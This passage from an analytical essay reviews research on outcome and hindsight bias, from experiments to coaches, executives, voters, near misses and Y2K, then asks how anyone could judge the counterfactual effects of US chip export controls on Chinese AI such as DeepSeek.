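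Participants also disagreed with Baron and Hershey's students about whether they should take the outcome into account. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher meant that they should. Some may have thought the question was about the possible outcomes that a physician has to weigh in advance, which obviously matter. But many of them probably believed that the actual result should count. Telling such people that the outcome influenced them won't change their verdict, since they already think it should.

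Only 44 people said that the outcome probably or definitely should not count. They rated successes at 1.71 and failures at 0.96 (d = 0.64, 95% CI 0.21 to 1.08). The interval is so wide that the bias in this group could be slight or as strong as in everyone else. But the result does show that people can reject the use of outcomes in principle and still be influenced by them.

Aiyer and colleagues asked two further questions to help explain the bias. Participants held the decision maker more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 versus 5.51 on a seven-point scale), the opposite of what one would expect if people mainly look for someone to blame. After a success, they were also more likely to think that most people would have made the same choice. An exploratory analysis suggests that this belief about other people accounts for about 15% of the bias, and the researchers detected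 no contribution from judgments of responsibility.

### Remembering less surprise than there was

Baron and Hershey fixed the odds to exclude hindsight bias, which Fischhoff had demonstrated in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In his first experiment, students read 150-word accounts of little-known events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. He gave them four possible results and asked how probable each had been, given the account. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the results as the actual one, which was false for three of these groups.

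Telling people a result raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who didn't know how a war between the British and the Gurkas ended gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while students who thought the British had won gave it 57.2%. The reported result also changed which facts students considered important. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it much less relevant.

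These students may have been learning from the result, as Hedden's defence of hindsight would suggest. Fischhoff accepted that a judge could reasonably revise a probability after learning what had happened, and that nobody can prove the true probability of a unique war. The students' answers in his next two experiments are harder to defend this way, because the questions had a right answer. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and others to guess the answers of students who hadn't known it. He could compare both sets with the answers of students who really hadn't known. The first group overestimated the probability of the reported result by 9.2 points, and the second by 8.7.

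He also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. An official who remembers expecting a policy's effects may be making the same honest mistake.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the result, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of d = 0.12. The other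 failure, by Pinto (2024), may not be independent evidence, since it examined symptoms of depression, as Seda and colleagues did, and reports its result in nearly the same words. The size of hindsight bias in short written cases is therefore uncertain. The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent, but the catalogue lists only one replication of Baron and Hershey, by Aiyer and colleagues.

Hindsight bias may partly be a side effect of useful learning. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Groß and colleagues (2023) found that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned only about other things of the same kind, and that their estimates of new things also improved. Someone who has followed AI closely since 2022 should now be better at predicting the effects of the next chip rule, but may be worse at remembering how uncertain the effects of the first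 one looked.

### Doctors, nurses and people who expect a verdict

Unlike students judging imaginary patients, who have no training and no personal stake, anaesthetists have medical training and a practical reason to care about outcome bias. A research project that began in 1985 used independent reviewers to decide how far poor care had contributed to injuries in closed insurance claims, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. If the severity of an injury swayed the reviewers, researchers would draw the wrong lessons about safety from the claims.

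In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Lewis and Simmons cite the study in *Prospective Outcome Bias* as evidence that outcome bias extends to health care.

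The anaesthetists' ratings are less clear-cut evidence of outcome bias than the ratings of gambles. Reviewers who have only a summary know less than the person who was in the operating theatre, so they might reasonably take a permanent injury as a sign that the care was worse than the summary indicates. Baron and Hershey made the same objection to an earlier experiment by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses judged a colleague who had, for example, left a bed rail down. Whether the patient fell affected how responsible the nurses thought the colleague was. But the nurses might also have inferred something about the patient from a fall, such as whether she was alert or had slept restlessly, that the colleague could have known at the time.

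Doctors' judgments don't always depend on the outcome. In a survey based on malpractice cases, changing the patient's symptoms substantially altered primary care physicians' views on whether the patient should have seen a specialist, but changing the outcome barely did. This may be partly because the physicians were asked what should have been done, not how well someone had done it. Aiyer and colleagues also mention research suggesting that the bias is weaker among senior medical staff and stronger when people are more conscious of their professional identity.

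Lewis and Simmons studied how people behave when they expect an outcome to affect their later view of a decision. They first asked 403 people to imagine paying $10 for 10 extra tickets in a 100-ticket raffle with a $200 prize. The extra tickets were a good purchase because they were worth $20 on average. Some participants imagined that they already held 60 tickets and won with one of those. Others imagined that they already held 30 and lost by a margin that the extra tickets could not have closed. The extra tickets did not change the outcome for either group, but the winners rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7 and the losers rated it 3.18. The two groups also started with different chances of winning, so this is a less clean test than the heart case.

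If people feel better about a cost when success follows it, they should be more willing to pay when success is already likely. Lewis and Simmons model this as

willingness to invest = (1 − w) × ΔE + w × E.

Here ΔE is the expected value that the investment adds, E is the expected value of the prize after the investment, and w is the weight that people give to E rather than ΔE. A person without this bias would have a w of zero. If w is 0.2 and the prize is $10, raising the chance of winning from 10% to 20% is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = $1.20, and raising it from 80% to 90% is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = $2.60, even though both add $1 of expected value.

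In a laboratory experiment with real prizes, participants were more likely to do a tedious typing task if it raised their chance of winning from, say, 85% to 97% than if it raised it from 3% to 15%. The odds that they would agree were about 3.5 times as high. Lewis and Simmons had confidently predicted the opposite, that people would try harder when their chances were poor.

The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in eight imaginary scenarios with higher stakes. In one, the head of a financial company could launch a lobbying campaign against a proposed regulation. Some participants were told the campaign would cut the chance of the regulation from 96% to 81%, and others from 19% to 4%. Both campaigns reduce the chance by 15 percentage points, but across the eight scenarios people were more willing to act when they were already likely to get the outcome they wanted. Outcome bias could therefore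 affect which ideas people back. A funder who dreads having paid for a failure may prefer an AI bill that would probably pass anyway to one that is unlikely to pass without help.

### Which remedies have worked

Telling people to ignore the outcome has done little to reduce its influence. When Fischhoff told people to disregard the result, its effect fell from 10.8 points to 9.2, a drop that could have been due to chance. Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding the confusion between decisions and consequences is not enough to eliminate it.

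The surest remedy for outcome bias is to hide the outcome from the person judging the decision, as Fischhoff did with the students who read only the account of the war. For an obscure decision, someone could do this by removing later events from the file before a reviewer saw it. This is hardly possible for the American chip controls, because anyone qualified to review them has heard of DeepSeek.

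Seeing both outcomes of a decision may reduce outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students, who saw both, rated success and failure more similarly than Aiyer and colleagues' participants, who saw only one. The gap was about a third smaller for the physician's decision and about 70% smaller for the patient's. The studies were 35 years apart and used different kinds of people, so the comparison is only suggestive. The students' explanation makes the effect more plausible, since many said they noticed that they had already rated the same decision and gave it the same rating again. A critic of a compute threshold could use the same method by writing two verdicts, one for the actual result and one for an equally plausible result in the other direction, and asking what besides luck justifies any difference between them.

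Emphasising the decision maker's intentions before asking people for a rating also seems to reduce outcome bias, according to work by Sezer and colleagues (2016) that Aiyer and colleagues cite. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that people tend to assume a result reflects thinking they can't see, and that describing the decision maker's thinking gives them something else to judge.

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews two remedies for hindsight bias. One is to let people consult a list of the reasons they gave before knowing the result, which significantly reduced the bias in laboratory research. The other is to have people explain how events could plausibly have turned out differently. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend that AI developers and governance teams record the reasons and forecasts behind their decisions by default and consult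 them in later reviews. They worry that after an alignment strategy fails, developers will think the failure was obvious in advance and avoid similar risks that were worth taking. They also fear that policymakers will concentrate on harms that have already occurred, such as algorithmic bias, and neglect ones that have not.

Their advice is sensible, but they did not test it on AI decisions. A record of the odds also would not remove outcome bias, since participants in the heart case were given the 8% figure and the outcome still changed their ratings.

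### Odds that nobody knows for an AI policy

Baron and Hershey could call the differences in ratings a bias because their students knew the true odds and could see whether the outcome was good. None of their cases concerned public policy, where evaluators may not know the odds or be able to tell whether the outcome was good. Every participant agreed that the patient's death was a failure, but Brookings and RAND disagreed about what DeepSeek's models showed about export controls.

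The fourth experiment added a little realistic uncertainty. In some cases one hospital study put the death rate at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to trust either more. The outcome bias was the same size as when the rate was known to be 8%. But the two estimates were close together, so the students could learn very little from a single death. A death is three times as likely at 12% as at 4%, so it should have raised their best estimate of the risk from 8% to 10%. At 10%, the operation would still have been worth 13.5 years of life on average.

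Experts on AI may disagree far more widely. Suppose a critic thinks it equally likely that a model's release carried a 1% or a 50% risk of serious misuse, for an average of 25.5%. If misuse then occurs, the higher figure becomes 50 times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to 49%. Even an unbiased critic would become much more worried about the next release. The critic should also think less of the people who approved the first one if competent people could have told at the time which figure was closer to the truth. If nobody could have told, the misuse does not make their decision any worse.

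This kind of experiment can't measure how much of a real critic's disapproval is justified, because nobody knows what the evidence really supported. Subtracting the average effect in the heart case, about one standard deviation, from critics' verdicts on chip controls or responsible scaling policies would be a mistake. The bias in those verdicts could be much smaller, since the critics have more to learn from the outcome, or much larger, since they aren't given fixed odds to judge by.

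## Records of real decisions rewarded or punished for luck

Real records show how people judge decisions when money, jobs or elections are at stake. But they seldom include the odds, which Baron and Hershey could give their students. Researchers therefore look for cases in which luck changed the result while the quality of the decision stayed almost the same. A team that wins by one point has usually played about as well as a team that loses by one. A rise in the world oil price enriches an oil company whoever runs it. If evaluators reward or punish people for such results, the researcher still has to rule out that the evaluators learned something from the result.

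### Coaches after narrow wins and losses

Coaches in the National Football League (NFL) decide each week how often their team should pass rather than run. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) uses records of 5,661 games from 1985 to 2009 to measure how far each team kept its passing strategy from one week to the next, with particular attention to games decided by six points or fewer. The winner of such a game was only 1.8 percentage points more likely than the loser to win its next one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

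Coaches still treated narrow wins and narrow losses differently. When a team passed ten percentage points more than average, it passed about 2.5 points more than average the next week if it had narrowly won, and 1.45 points more if it had narrowly lost. The gap was wider in the second half of the season, when coaches already knew their teams well and one more result should have mattered less.

The economists explain this with a small change to Bayes' rule. An unbiased coach multiplies the odds that his plan is right by the likelihood ratio of the final margin. A biased coach also multiplies them by some factor k after a win, or divides them by k after a loss, although knowing who won adds no information beyond the margin. Suppose a coach starts with odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of his plan, and a one-point margin is almost uninformative. An unbiased coach stays about 55% confident and keeps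 the plan whether he wins or loses by a point. If k is 1.5, a biased coach rises to 64% after a one-point win and falls to 44% after a one-point loss, so he abandons the plan after the loss.

The model also explains why successful coaches can look less biased than they are. A coach whose team has won all its games is so confident in his strategy that he won't change it after a single loss, even if he gives that loss too much weight. In the records, teams that had won every earlier game kept their strategy to about the same degree after a win or a loss. Teams that had lost every earlier game kept it after a win and dropped it completely after another loss.

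Coaches also reacted to results they should have expected. Betting markets predict each game's margin, and a coach who loses by that margin has learned nothing new about his plan. Yet Lefgren and colleagues found that coaches reacted almost identically to the predicted and unpredicted parts of the margin.

The passing rate is an imperfect measure of strategy, however, because teams that fall behind usually pass more to catch up. The rate in a lost game therefore partly reflects the score, which could make strategies look less stable after losses. The version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* published in *Management Science* largely avoids this problem by studying basketball coaches, who choose their starting players before the game.

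The economists studied more than 20,000 National Basketball Association games and found that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win, according to *The Blame Game*, an article one of them wrote for Behavioral Scientist. The university's summary, BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, reports a larger gap, with coaches changing the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two accounts may define a close game differently. BYU News also gives a model-based estimate that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

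The coaches may have been learning something from narrow losses. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after, but the later records might match because the losing coaches had found and fixed a real weakness. Free throws provide better evidence, because a coach has almost no influence over how accurately opponents shoot them and betting markets cannot predict it. When opponents made 80% of their free throws rather than 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starting players, and nothing about the line-up could explain that difference. The effect is small, as one would expect, because at 25 free throws a game the extra accuracy adds only 2.5 points and seldom changes who wins.

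A later paper, *Replication* (2023), confirmed the result for the NBA and found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and the NFL. It also found that the bias had weakened over time in some cases, so experience or better statistics may reduce it.

### Goals off the post

Luck is easier to isolate in a single shot than in a whole game. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar, where a few centimetres decide whether the ball goes in. Of these shots, 2,387 became goals and 10,679 bounced away. The researchers matched each goal with failed shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance.

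According to an article in The Conversation about the study, journalists still gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. The ratings are partly defensible, because a goal helps the team however it goes in, and a journalist may be rating a player's contribution rather than skill. The extra playing time is harder to defend because it is a decision about the future. The scorers did not play better in the next match, and there was no reason to expect them to.

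The same article describes how early luck can have lasting effects. Young Dutch researchers who just qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who just missed it, although they did not publish more in the following years. The grant may have helped them in other ways, but later funders may also have seen it as a sign of talent. An AI rule that succeeded by luck could benefit similarly if other governments copied it and people then took its popularity as evidence that it was sound.

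Experiments suggest that the problem is general. In *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) found that people attribute success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

### Executives and lucky dollars

Holmström's informativeness principle implies that a company should not pay its chief executive for gains she did nothing to produce, at least when the board can see where they came from. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested this in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, using several measures of luck, which they defined as observable shocks to a company's performance beyond the executive's control. They estimated how much of a company's performance each shock explained, then checked whether pay rose with that part.

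Bertrand and Mullainathan found that chief executives' pay responded as much to a dollar of company value added by luck as to a dollar of added value in general. Suppose a company's value rises by $100 million, $60 million of it because of a higher oil price, and the board usually pays the chief executive $3,000 for each million dollars of added value. She would receive $300,000 if the board ignored the role of luck, but $120,000 if it paid her only for the other $40 million.

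This is strong evidence that companies reward luck, but weaker evidence of outcome bias. Bertrand and Mullainathan favour an explanation they call skimming, in which executives have captured the process that sets their pay and take more when there is more to take. Their comparison of companies with different standards of governance fitted this explanation. If it is right, the boards may have understood that the gains were lucky. Later researchers have also suggested an innocent explanation. When an industry booms, rival companies will offer its executives more, so a board may have to match those offers to keep a good one. In either case, an outsider can infer little from a large bonus about what the board thought of the executive's decisions.

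People also lose their jobs over results they didn't control. Lefgren and colleagues cite earlier research by two of them showing that NFL teams decide whether to fire or keep coaches based partly on performance outside the coach's control. They also cite Wolfers (2002), who found that voters are less likely to support incumbents in bad economic times, even when the incumbents could not have caused the difficulties.

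### Voters, relief and preparedness

Voters also influence how much a government spends to prevent disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. This estimate depends on many assumptions about damage that never happened, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, preparedness would still save $1.50 for every dollar spent.

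Voters may be learning something from disaster relief, since a quick, generous response is evidence that an administration is competent, and people who receive help know they received it. Few people know how much the government spent on strengthening levees, so a voter who fails to reward that spending may be uninformed rather than biased. The effect on politicians is much the same either way. Healy and Malhotra conclude that the government invests too little in preparedness because officials gain nothing from it at elections.

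Other researchers dispute that voters are indifferent to preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness and could improve their chances of re-election by responding to it. Both findings could be right, because voters may value preparedness in principle and still fail to reward it on election day, when they can see relief but not the floods that were prevented. Legislators will also underspend on preparedness if they wrongly believe that voters don't care.

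The difficulty applies to any policy of prevention. Suppose an agency spends $1 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster from 5% to 2%. The spending prevents $3 million of damage a year on average, but no single year's outcome shows that benefit. In 98 years out of 100 there is no disaster, and critics can say the $1 million was wasted. In the other two, the disaster happens anyway, and critics can say the agency failed.

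### Near misses that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that managers fail to learn from these events because they count them as successes and so feel safer. According to the published screens from one of their experiments, all the participants saw the same failure data, but only one group also read about near misses. The shared data matter because Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they can calculate, and people who know the odds have no reason to feel safer after being lucky.

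Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the odds, so surviving a danger is some evidence that it was small. But a near miss is also evidence that the danger was large. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a safety barrier fails 1% or 10% of the time, and that when it fails, luck prevents a disaster half the time. If the barrier then fails and luck prevents a disaster, the engineer's belief in the 10% figure should rise from 50% to 91%, because this outcome is ten times as likely at that failure rate. A manager who records only that there was no disaster will correctly lower the same belief slightly, to about 49%, because the record omits the barrier's failure.

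How people interpret a near miss can change their response. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, using groups with different levels of real expertise. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Some near misses could also prompt people to act, particularly when people saw them as disasters that had almost happened.

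According to an article from AIHA, an association for occupational health and safety professionals, most people dismiss a near miss as a false alarm, and hardly anyone outside the safety profession sees it as a warning until an accident occurs. An AI developer whose model gets past most of its safeguards without doing any harm would face the same choice of whether to report the incident as a success or treat it as a weakness to fix.

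### The year-2000 computer bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they risked reading 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion over five years fixing this, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an article written soon afterwards. Only minor faults occurred in the new year, including a $91,000 late fee on a video rental. People have argued ever since about whether the work prevented a disaster or none was coming, and critics have similarly questioned whether the staged release of GPT-2 was necessary.

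The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded that most of the Y2K spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. The best evidence for this view is that Italy and Paraguay, which spent little, seemed to fare as well as the United States, which spent $100 billion. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* makes the same point about Russia, China and small African countries. According to Chris Barton in the *New Zealand Herald*, the research company IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion. That is 14% to 35% of the estimated total, so IDC's criticism was much milder than Quiggin's.

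Defenders of the work reply that these countries were not comparable. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission, objected that IDC had looked at Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended far less on technology than New Zealand, Britain or the United States. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that those countries were also more used to coping with failures. It argues that many faults occurred, but that thousands of people had worked to keep them isolated and undramatic. The Economist's *Panic postponed* (2000) points out that countries and businesses that started late could use what the early starters had learned. Part of Italy's safety may therefore have come from other people's spending. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, cites The Gambia, which had major problems that night, as proof that the bug was real.

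The quiet new year in the United States does little to decide between the two sides, since both would have predicted it. Italy is more informative. Suppose a critic thinks the danger was equally likely to have been serious or exaggerated, and that Italy had a 95% chance of a quiet new year if it was exaggerated. If Italy was as exposed as the United States, its chance of escaping a serious danger was perhaps 20%, and its quiet new year should raise the critic's belief that the danger was exaggerated from 50% to 83%. If Italy had borrowed other countries' solutions or relied less on computers, that chance might have been 70%, and the belief should rise to only 58%. The argument is therefore mostly about how similar the countries were, which makes Russia weak evidence and Italy better.

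Comparing sectors within one country avoids some of this difficulty. Before the date change, the US Department of Commerce reported that energy, finance, telecommunications and transport, on which the rest of the economy depends, had invested the most. The least prepared sectors included schools, health care and smaller businesses, where the department expected faults to have limited effects and be fairly easy to fix. Those sectors also came through, which suggests that a good deal of the spending on less critical systems was unnecessary. But this is not evidence that banks and power companies could have done without their spending.

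Some of the evidence on whether the spending was reasonable at the time dates from before the outcome. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, argues that the best response in most cases was "fix on failure", which meant repairing faults as they appeared. This is sensible for a school's payroll but not for a power station, where the first failure could be very expensive. He also notes that the consultancy Gartner expected about 30% of failures to occur before 2000. If an unprepared country was due to suffer ten serious failures, and each had a 30% chance of coming early, there was only about a 3% chance that none would appear before the new year. Yet 1999 passed without any serious incidents, even in countries that had done little. Gartner's figure was a guess, and the early faults might have been milder, but the quiet year was a good reason to expect fewer problems.

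Most officials and commentators did not change their minds. They advised people not to travel to countries such as Italy and Russia, and governments withdrew non-essential embassy staff. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, said afterwards that American analysts might have wrongly assumed the rest of the world used computers as American businesses did. A critic can fault these late warnings without relying on hindsight. The case against officials who began repairs in the mid-1990s is much weaker, because they could not learn from the quiet year or from other people's repairs.

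Every team that repaired a system learned which faults it contained and what they would have done on 1 January 2000. Better records of those findings would have shown much of what would have happened without the repairs. But the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) complained in *The Millennium Bug*, three weeks before the new year, that many organisations had spent a fortune on the problem and refused to share their findings. He examined Cambridge University's systems himself and published his reasons not to panic. If AI developers recorded what their safeguards stopped and let outsiders check the records, evaluators would have evidence to examine after a quiet year.

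## Estimating what would have happened without US chip export controls

Anyone who calls the US chip controls a success or a failure is comparing what has happened since October 2022 with a guess about what would have happened without them. Researchers have several methods for making such guesses less arbitrary, but all of them are hard to apply to the controls.

### Building a counterfactual

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a similar group that it leaves alone. Suppose a government restricts some chip firms, whose output then grows from 100 to 110, while the output of comparable unrestricted firms grows from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is

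(110 − 100) − (130 − 100) = −20.

If restricted firms' output grew from 100 to 110 units while comparison firms' output grew from 100 to 130, the method would estimate that the restrictions reduced the restricted firms' output by 20 units, even though it grew by 10%. This estimate assumes that both groups would have grown equally without the policy. Evaluators can check whether they grew equally beforehand, but not whether they would have continued to. The method also assumes that the policy did not affect the comparison firms. If 10 of their 30 extra units came from customers who could no longer buy from the restricted firms, they would have reached only 120 without the policy, and the true effect on the restricted firms was −10 units.

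When a policy affects one country, no other single country may be similar enough to serve as the comparison. Synthetic control combines several countries, weighting them so that the mixture matches the affected country before the policy. Suppose that before the policy, output was 100 in the restricted country, 120 in country A and 70 in country B. A mixture of 60% A and 40% B also gives 100. If A later reaches 150 and B reaches 90, the mixture reaches 126. If the restricted country reaches 110, its estimated loss is 16. This method is hard to apply to Chinese AI because few countries are suitable for the mixture. Only the United States has an AI industry of similar size, and the controls affect it too.

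Financial economists use event studies to measure the effect of news on share prices. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. If the shares fall 4% on the day of an announcement, when the market's movement predicted a 1% rise, the abnormal return is −5%. For a company worth $20 billion, that is a $1 billion loss in market value. The result measures what investors expected on that day, which may turn out to be wrong.

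Process tracing tests a suspected cause without a comparison group, by checking whether each step from cause to effect left the traces it should have. If the controls held back a Chinese laboratory, its engineers should have spent effort working around the limits of the permitted chips. A trace is stronger evidence if it would be unlikely without the effect, so complaints about a chip shortage prove little when every AI company is short of chips.

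### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Few AI policies provide a better natural experiment, because the ban was sudden and programmers in the rest of Europe kept their access.

In a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Using synthetic control on Google searches and on traffic through Tor, an anonymous browsing network, they also found that Italians turned to tools for getting round the ban.

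In a 2024 paper on the same ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found a different result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The paper used a different sample and measure of output from the earlier study. If estimates can differ this much in nearly ideal conditions, a single confident figure for the effect of the chip controls deserves suspicion.

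Neither paper could show whether the ban was worthwhile. The authority wanted to protect personal data, and OpenAI gave users more control over theirs before it restored the service, a benefit that can't be measured from people's code. Four weeks is also too short for companies to change their tools or for beginners to gain or lose skills. The estimates are for a ban that people could evade, not for a country without ChatGPT. Similarly, an evaluator can try to estimate the effect of the chip controls as Washington enforced them, but nobody has observed what happens when China can't get the chips.

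### The rule of October 2022 and the H800

In 2018, before its best-known chip export rule, the US started pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. ASML is the only maker of these machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC would otherwise have received its first in 2019, according to Chris Miller's *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

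The October 2022 rule was aimed at AI. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, officials wanted to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, and to prevent China from making such chips or the equipment for making them. Miller attributes the rule to officials' interest in scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute.

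None of these goals came with a number or a date. Impairing something means making it worse than it would otherwise have been, so a goal to impair involves a comparison with what would have happened without the controls. A strong Chinese model is not enough to show that Washington missed that goal.

The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which draws on interviews with government and industry sources, officials expected the rule to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a chip that exceeded only one limit. They did not realise that Nvidia could alter finished chips, which contain electrical fuses for switching off defective parts.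 Nvidia blew some of these fuses to slow the A100's interconnect without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 followed after minor redesign.

Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, ten months before Washington banned both chips. In the year to the end of October 2023, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China, including chips that few people use for AI. There was little reason to smuggle chips that year, because the legal ones were almost as good as the forbidden ones. By early 2024, large operations were smuggling H100s into China, according to CSIS's industry sources. The revision therefore reduced China's supply by less than the legal sales it stopped, because smuggling replaced some of them.

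### Huawei's phone and DeepSeek's models

In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with an advanced chip that SMIC had made without EUV machines. Many commentators declared the controls a failure. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) still cites the phone as a case of controls failing to prevent what they targeted. The phone disproved any claim that China could not make such a chip at all. But it did not show how many SMIC could make or at what cost, and a company building AI data centres needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

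DeepSeek's R1 model caused a much larger reaction in January 2025. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. Chinese state media celebrated a breakthrough against American restrictions, and the law professor Angela Zhang argued, much as Brookings did, that Washington had inadvertently spurred Chinese innovation by limiting access to chips.

This argument compares DeepSeek with a hypothetical DeepSeek that had plenty of chips and less reason to use them efficiently. CSIS objects that American companies with plenty of chips were also working on efficiency, and that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was preoccupied with efficient computing before any controls existed. CSIS expects that the same engineers would have built something stronger with more chips. It also considers it entirely possible that China would already have overtaken the United States without the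 controls, since Chinese companies had been spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones. That last claim is a guess about a whole industry and has much less support than the point about efficiency.

RAND instead compares the real DeepSeek with one that faced effective controls from the start. That DeepSeek would have had to train its V3 model on the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market with 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. On the same number of H20s, training would have taken about 380 days if the whole difference in performance carried over. DeepSeek could have shortened this by buying more chips, so part of the loss would have been financial.

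The famous $5.6 million training cost of V3 is the same number of chip-hours multiplied by $2. Critics who use it to argue that V3 was cheap are counting only the final training run and leaving out the hundreds of earlier experiments and the price of the chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

It is also unclear how much the controls hampered DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. RAND reports that better algorithms halve the compute a developer needs every eight months. If so, needing two to four times as much compute is equivalent to losing 8 to 16 months of progress. If RAND is right that the H800 matched the banned H100, DeepSeek succeeded under a rule that barely restricted it. If Liang is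 right, the rule was already hampering Chinese companies and DeepSeek succeeded despite it. Neither reading supports the claim that chip controls can't work.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay under the 2023 export limits. In April 2025, after DeepSeek's release, the Commerce Department closed that gap too by requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) accepted that Washington should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but called the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the department said it would grant the licences.

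The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) saw the reversal as part of a growing realisation that the controls were hurting American exporters, speeding up Chinese innovation and exposing the United States to retaliation over critical minerals. But a government can reverse a sound policy because a company lobbied well, so the reversal is mainly evidence about politics in Washington. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) responded to such criticisms in September, arguing that the evidence showed the opposite and that imperfect controls can still be powerful.

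Beijing then complicated every verdict. Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser when the Biden administration wrote the original rule, called the decision "nuts". The January 2026 regulation replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold to American customers and required independent testing (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, defended it by arguing that controls should evolve with technology.

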